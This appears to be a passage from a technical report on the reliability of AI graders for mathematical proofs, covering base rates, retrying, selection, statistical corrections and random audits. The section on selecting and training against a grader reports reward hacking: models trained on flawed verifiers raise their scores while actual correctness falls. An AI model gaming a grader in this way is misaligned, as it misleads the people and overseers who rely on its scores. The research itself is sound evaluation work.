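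In general, if *s* is the share of submissions that are sound, *a* the share of sound proofs that the grader accepts and *f* its false acceptance rate, then

share of accepted proofs that are sound = *as* / (*as* + *f*(1 − *s*))

The table adds a collection with the same share of sound proofs as *QEDBENCH*:

| Sound submissions | Accepted, sound | Accepted, flawed | Accepted proofs that are sound | Rejected proofs that are sound |
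|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.7% | 609 | 65 | 90% | 21% |
| 20% | 180 | 160 | 53% | 3% |
| 2% | 18 | 196 | 8% | 0.3% |

When sound proofs are rare, the grader's rejections are very reliable but its acceptances are not. In the last row, the false acceptance rate would have to be about 0.2% for 90% of accepted proofs to be sound. GPT-5.2's rate on competition proofs was 5%.

Shares as low as 2% do occur on open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a search program that looked for formal proofs for 353 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and resolved nine (2.5%). In another project, a model screened 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Experts evaluated the results and counted 13 problems as addressed, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include both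 new and old solutions and some of the problems may not have been open.

By contrast, First Proof's first batch had ten problems, and expert reviewers judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions to be correct, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The same grader would therefore deserve much more trust on those problems than on a list of Erdős problems.

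### Retrying until the grader accepts

A team can also have a model keep trying until the grader accepts one of its proofs. This raises the chance of getting an accepted proof, but doesn't make that proof more likely to be sound. Suppose 2% of the model's attempts at a hard problem are sound, and the attempts are independent. With the same grader, the chance of getting at least one acceptance is 21% with one attempt and 91% with ten. In either case, the accepted proof has only an 8% chance of being sound.

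In a mixed collection, retrying lowers the overall quality of the accepted proofs. Suppose there are 50 easy problems, where 80% of attempts are sound, and 50 hard ones, where 2% are. The last column subtracts one point for each flawed proof and adds one for each sound proof:

| Attempts allowed | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are sound | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
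| 1 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 76% | 25.1 |
| 2 | 46.2 | 20.0 | 70% | 26.3 |
| 3 | 48.9 | 26.2 | 65% | 22.7 |
| 10 | 51.2 | 44.3 | 54% | 6.9 |

The grader accepts a proof for most easy problems straight away, so later attempts go mainly to the hard ones. Raising the limit from three attempts to ten adds about two sound proofs and 18 flawed ones. Even if the extra attempts used no resources, the team should stop at two attempts.

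Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. Models wrote programs until one passed a limited set of tests, and a more thorough set then showed which accepted programs were wrong. The share of wrong programs rose with the number of attempts, sharply for some models and slowly for others. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all.

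Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the limited tests. If a strong model's single attempts are correct more often than a weak model's accepted ones, the weak model cannot match the strong model's accuracy, however many times it retries. Stroebl and colleagues tested only code, but this argument applies to any grader that accepts some flawed work.

Retrying is safe if the false acceptance rate is very low. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that the loss from false acceptances is at most the number of attempts times the average false acceptance rate. With a rate of 0.1% and ten attempts, the success rate is at most one percentage point lower than with a grader that never accepts flawed work. With a rate of 20% and ten attempts, the bound is 200 percentage points, which is too large to be useful.

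Grading each attempt several times can lower the error rate. *Heimdall* (2025) reports that majority voting over repeated checks made the grader less likely both to accept wrong solutions and to reject correct ones on problems from the AIME, an American high school math competition. Those problems have short numerical answers, though, and voting can't remove errors that all the checks share.

A formal proof checker such as Lean avoids the problem, provided that the formal statement is right. If the program that searched for proofs of the 353 Erdős problems had instead written one ordinary proof per problem for the grader in the example, the grader would have accepted about 69 flawed proofs and eight sound ones. A formal checker rejects the flawed attempts, but it also rejects a correct argument if the model can't formalise it.

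### Selecting and training on a grader's score

Choosing the highest-scoring proof also favours proofs that the grader has overrated. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of the work's true quality, the grader's biases and random error. The highest-scoring proof is likely to be better than average, but bias or random error has probably also raised its score.

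Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a grader selects the best outputs. A grader could be right about 980 of 1,000 proofs and still give its 20 highest scores to the 20 flawed proofs it misjudged. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that results depend on how accurate the grader is on high-scoring outputs.

The number of attempts the selection started from also matters. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from about 4,000 attempted problems, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. To judge how far to trust an unverified manuscript, a reader would need to know how OpenAI chose which results to release and how often that process accepts a flawed proof.

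A grader's errors can do more harm in training than in selection. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If some flawed outputs score well, the model can learn to produce more of them. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score rises while true quality falls.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on training with a flawed verifier. During training, the share of outputs that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct outputs fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five training runs showed the same pattern. The experiment shows how far a grader's scores can differ from actual correctness, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

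*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a small model graded solutions to grade-school math problems with access to the correct answers. The scores it gave rose sharply during training, but accuracy on new problems peaked early. Two methods of restraining the training reduced the effect. With one of them, a weaker grader produced results as good as a stronger grader did without it, so an imperfect grader can still be useful in training.

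Scores for written explanations can also become inflated. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), responses flagged for unsupported claims of correctness averaged 0.83 out of 1. When a model regraded them under stricter instructions, the average fell to 0.42. Because these responses were already suspect, the average over all responses would have fallen less.

The same problem can arise without any training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes experiments where a model repeatedly revised its work in response to a grader. The grader's score could keep rising while the quality of the work declined.

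The grader may therefore make more errors after selection or training than the team measured beforehand. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points to evidence that gains on a model's own grading may not show up under stronger graders. The team needs new expert labels for the outputs it intends to use. Between rounds of labelling, it can check for problems with a separate grader kept out of training.

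### Correcting an average

If a team only wants to know what share of a collection is sound, it can correct for the grader's errors. The grader's acceptance rate *A* combines the sound proofs it accepts and the flawed ones:

*A* = *as* + *f*(1 − *s*)

Solving for *s* gives the *Rogan–Gladen formula*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

*s* = (*A* − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model graders. In *QEDBENCH*, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 72.2% of all proofs, 87.7% of the sound ones and 39.6% of the flawed ones, so

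*s* = (0.722 − 0.396) / (0.877 − 0.396) = 0.68

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The formula's result matching this figure only illustrates the algebra, because both error rates come from the same proofs and expert verdicts. To learn anything new, the team would have to apply the formula to proofs that experts have not labelled, and assume the error rates are the same there.

A change of field can break that assumption. Here are two invented fields where the grader's error rates differ from DeepSeek-V3's overall rates:

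| | Lenient field | Harsh field |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that are sound | 30% | 95% |
| Sound proofs accepted | 95% | 75% |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 60% | 30% |
| All proofs accepted | 70.5% | 72.8% |
| Estimate using the overall error rates | 64% | 69% |

The corrected estimates are only five points apart, although the true shares differ by 65 points. Real differences between fields may be smaller, but DeepSeek-V3's error rates probably varied in the study by Gonzalez and colleagues. Its average score in complex analysis was 0.14 below the experts', but rejecting 12.3% of sound proofs would lower the average by at most 0.12, even if every rejected proof got zero.

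The remedy is to measure the grader's error rates separately in each field. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a statistical method with a version for graders whose accuracy varies across the material. Error rates may also differ from one solver to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the rates are the same for all of them.

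The formula also magnifies small errors when *a* and *f* are close together. If the false acceptance rate were actually four points higher than measured, the estimate from DeepSeek-V3's verdicts would fall by about three points. The estimate from Llama 4 Maverick, which accepted nearly all sound proofs and three-quarters of flawed ones, would fall by about seven. If a grader accepts sound and flawed proofs equally often, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer.

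A published estimate therefore needs an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the error rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in a labelled set, then classified 65,704 pairs. To calculate the interval, the researchers repeatedly resampled the papers and the error rates, applying the formula each time. This interval still assumes that the error rates are the same for all pairs.

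### Estimating from a labelled sample

A safer method is to have experts label a random sample of the same collection. In Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, the grader's average on the whole collection is corrected by its average error on the sample:

estimate = grader's pass rate on the collection − (grader's pass rate on the sample − experts' pass rate on the sample)

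Suppose a grader passes 74% of 5,000 chains. On a separate random sample of 200 chains from the same source, it passes 75% and experts pass 66%. The grader's pass rate on the sample is nine points higher than the experts', so the estimated expert pass rate for the 5,000 chains is 74% − 9% = 65%.

This method works even if the grader is inaccurate or its error rates differ from those in another study, but the labelled sample must come from the same source as the rest of the data. If the experts labelled only algebra proofs, the nine-point correction might be wrong for combinatorics. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) tested the method independently and found that its confidence intervals were valid, while treating predictions as real labels generally gave invalid ones.

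The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*V*/*n* + *W*/*N*)

where *n* is the number of labelled chains, *N* the number of others, *V* the variance of the difference between the grader's and the experts' verdicts, and *W* the variance of the grader's verdicts. If the grader and the experts disagree on 18% of the sample, *V* is about 0.172 and *W* is about 0.192. The margin is then 5.9 points, compared with 6.6 points for the experts' labels alone.

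Without the grader, a margin of 5.9 points would take about 250 expert labels. The grader's 5,000 verdicts therefore replace only about 50 expert labels, or 38 hours of work at 46 minutes each. The verdicts give a very precise estimate of the grader's pass rate, but the correction still depends on the 200 chains that experts labeled.

A refinement called *PPI++* gives the grader's verdicts less weight when they are less informative:

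estimate = experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on the collection − grader's pass rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. The best value in the example is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 65.4% and a margin of 5.4 points. The gain rises to about 98 extra labels.

### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much labelling any method of this kind can save. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts', a sample of *n* labels can be worth at most

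*n* / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many more chains the grader marks. The result applies to pass-or-fail verdicts, a labelled sample drawn uniformly at random, and estimates that are right on average. It also assumes that the method uses only the verdicts and not the content of the chains. In the example, ρ² is about 0.34, so the 200 labels can be worth at most 304.

Their best-known result limits the gain to twice the number of labels. This limit applies when the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its own task. A new model that is better at proofs than the grader is at grading them would meet this condition. In the example, the grader agrees with the experts on 82% of chains and the model succeeds on only 66%, so the limit doesn't automatically apply. The general formula still limits the gain to about 1.52 times.

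High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that a grader will save any expert labels. Suppose experts pass 90% of proofs and a grader passes 90% at random without reading them. The two agree 82% of the time, and the grader's pass rate is right on average. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the experts', so they save no labels. To cut the expert labels needed by a factor of ten on a collection where half the proofs are sound, a grader that wrongly passes and wrongly fails proofs equally often would have to agree with the experts about 97% of the time.

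Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on comparisons of chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when there is enough data to train a specialised grader. Grading separate groups of chains or using the grader's confidence instead of a pass-or-fail verdict can also help somewhat.

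### Which uses need an expert

A corrected average doesn't show which proofs are flawed, so whether a team can rely on the grader depends mainly on what happens to each proof after the verdict:

| Use | Role of the grader | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what an expert reads first | Sorts the proofs | The proofs they read |
| Commenting on a draft | Suggests possible errors | Each objection, before changing the draft |
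| Estimating a model's pass rate | Marks the whole collection | A random sample of that model's work |
| Discarding cheap attempts | Rejects without review | A random sample of the rejections |
| Publishing a proof or building on it | Screens submissions | Every acceptance |
| Failing a student | Provides a second opinion | Every failing mark |

Screening can save a lot of time even when the grader's acceptances are unreliable. At 46 minutes per proof, reading 1,000 submissions would take about 770 hours. If 2% of them are sound, reading only the 214 that the grader accepts would take about 165 hours but would probably miss two of the 20 sound proofs.

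Experts should review every acceptance when one mistake would have serious consequences, when sound proofs are rare, or when the solver has retried or trained against the grader. Their review is also needed when other work will depend on the result, because a false lemma can invalidate every proof that uses it. A formal proof can replace this review once someone has checked its statement. Experts can also notice things that a check for soundness doesn't cover, such as the existing solutions to the eight Erdős problems.

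### Drawing a random audit

When experts don't read every chain the grader accepts, they should regularly check a random sample of its grades. The sample must include accepted chains, because authors have a reason to complain about wrong rejections, but few will complain when a grader passes their flawed proof.

The grader's own record can't show how many failures it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the model grader reported no failures. The Rogan–Gladen formula could not recover the true failure rate from that result, and the study concludes that only independent human labels could put a limit on that rate.

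To choose chains for an audit, the team first finalizes the grader's verdicts and lists all the chains in two groups, accepted and rejected. It then uses random numbers to select chains from each group, so nobody can predict which ones the experts will read. The experts receive chains from both groups mixed together, without the grader's verdicts. If the chains come from different fields or solvers, the team can divide the groups further, as long as every chain has a known chance of selection.

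Suppose the grader has accepted 3,700 of 5,000 chains and rejected 1,300. Experts audit 150 accepted chains and find 27 flawed, and audit 50 rejected chains and find 9 sound. Scaling up each group gives:

| Group | Chains | Estimated sound | Estimated flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,700 | 3,034 | 666 |
| Rejected | 1,300 | 234 | 1,066 |
| Total | 5,000 | 3,268 | 1,732 |

About 65% of the chains are sound. The grader accepted 666 of the 1,732 flawed chains, a false acceptance rate of 38%, and 18% of all the chains it accepted are flawed.

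A team that mainly worries about accepted chains may want to audit more of them, say 180 accepted and 20 rejected. At the same error rates, the experts would find about 32 flawed chains among the accepted ones and 16 among the rejected ones. Calculating the false acceptance rate from these raw counts would give 67%, which is too high because the audit underrepresents rejected chains. Each accepted chain in the audit represents about 21 accepted chains, and each rejected one represents about 65 rejected chains. With those weights, the rate is again close to 39%.

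If the team uses the grader's scores to select or train models, it should also audit a larger share of the highest-scoring chains. Experts can read other chains that look suspicious or have drawn complaints, but the team has to leave these out of its error-rate estimates because they aren't a random sample.

Before an audit, the team should decide what result would make it stop relying on the grader. Finding no flaws in an audit of 50 accepted chains only shows that the share of flawed acceptances is probably below about 6%, by the 3/*n* rule. An audit that does find errors removes only those in the sample. In the example, the experts found 27 flawed chains among those the grader had accepted, leaving about 639 unidentified.
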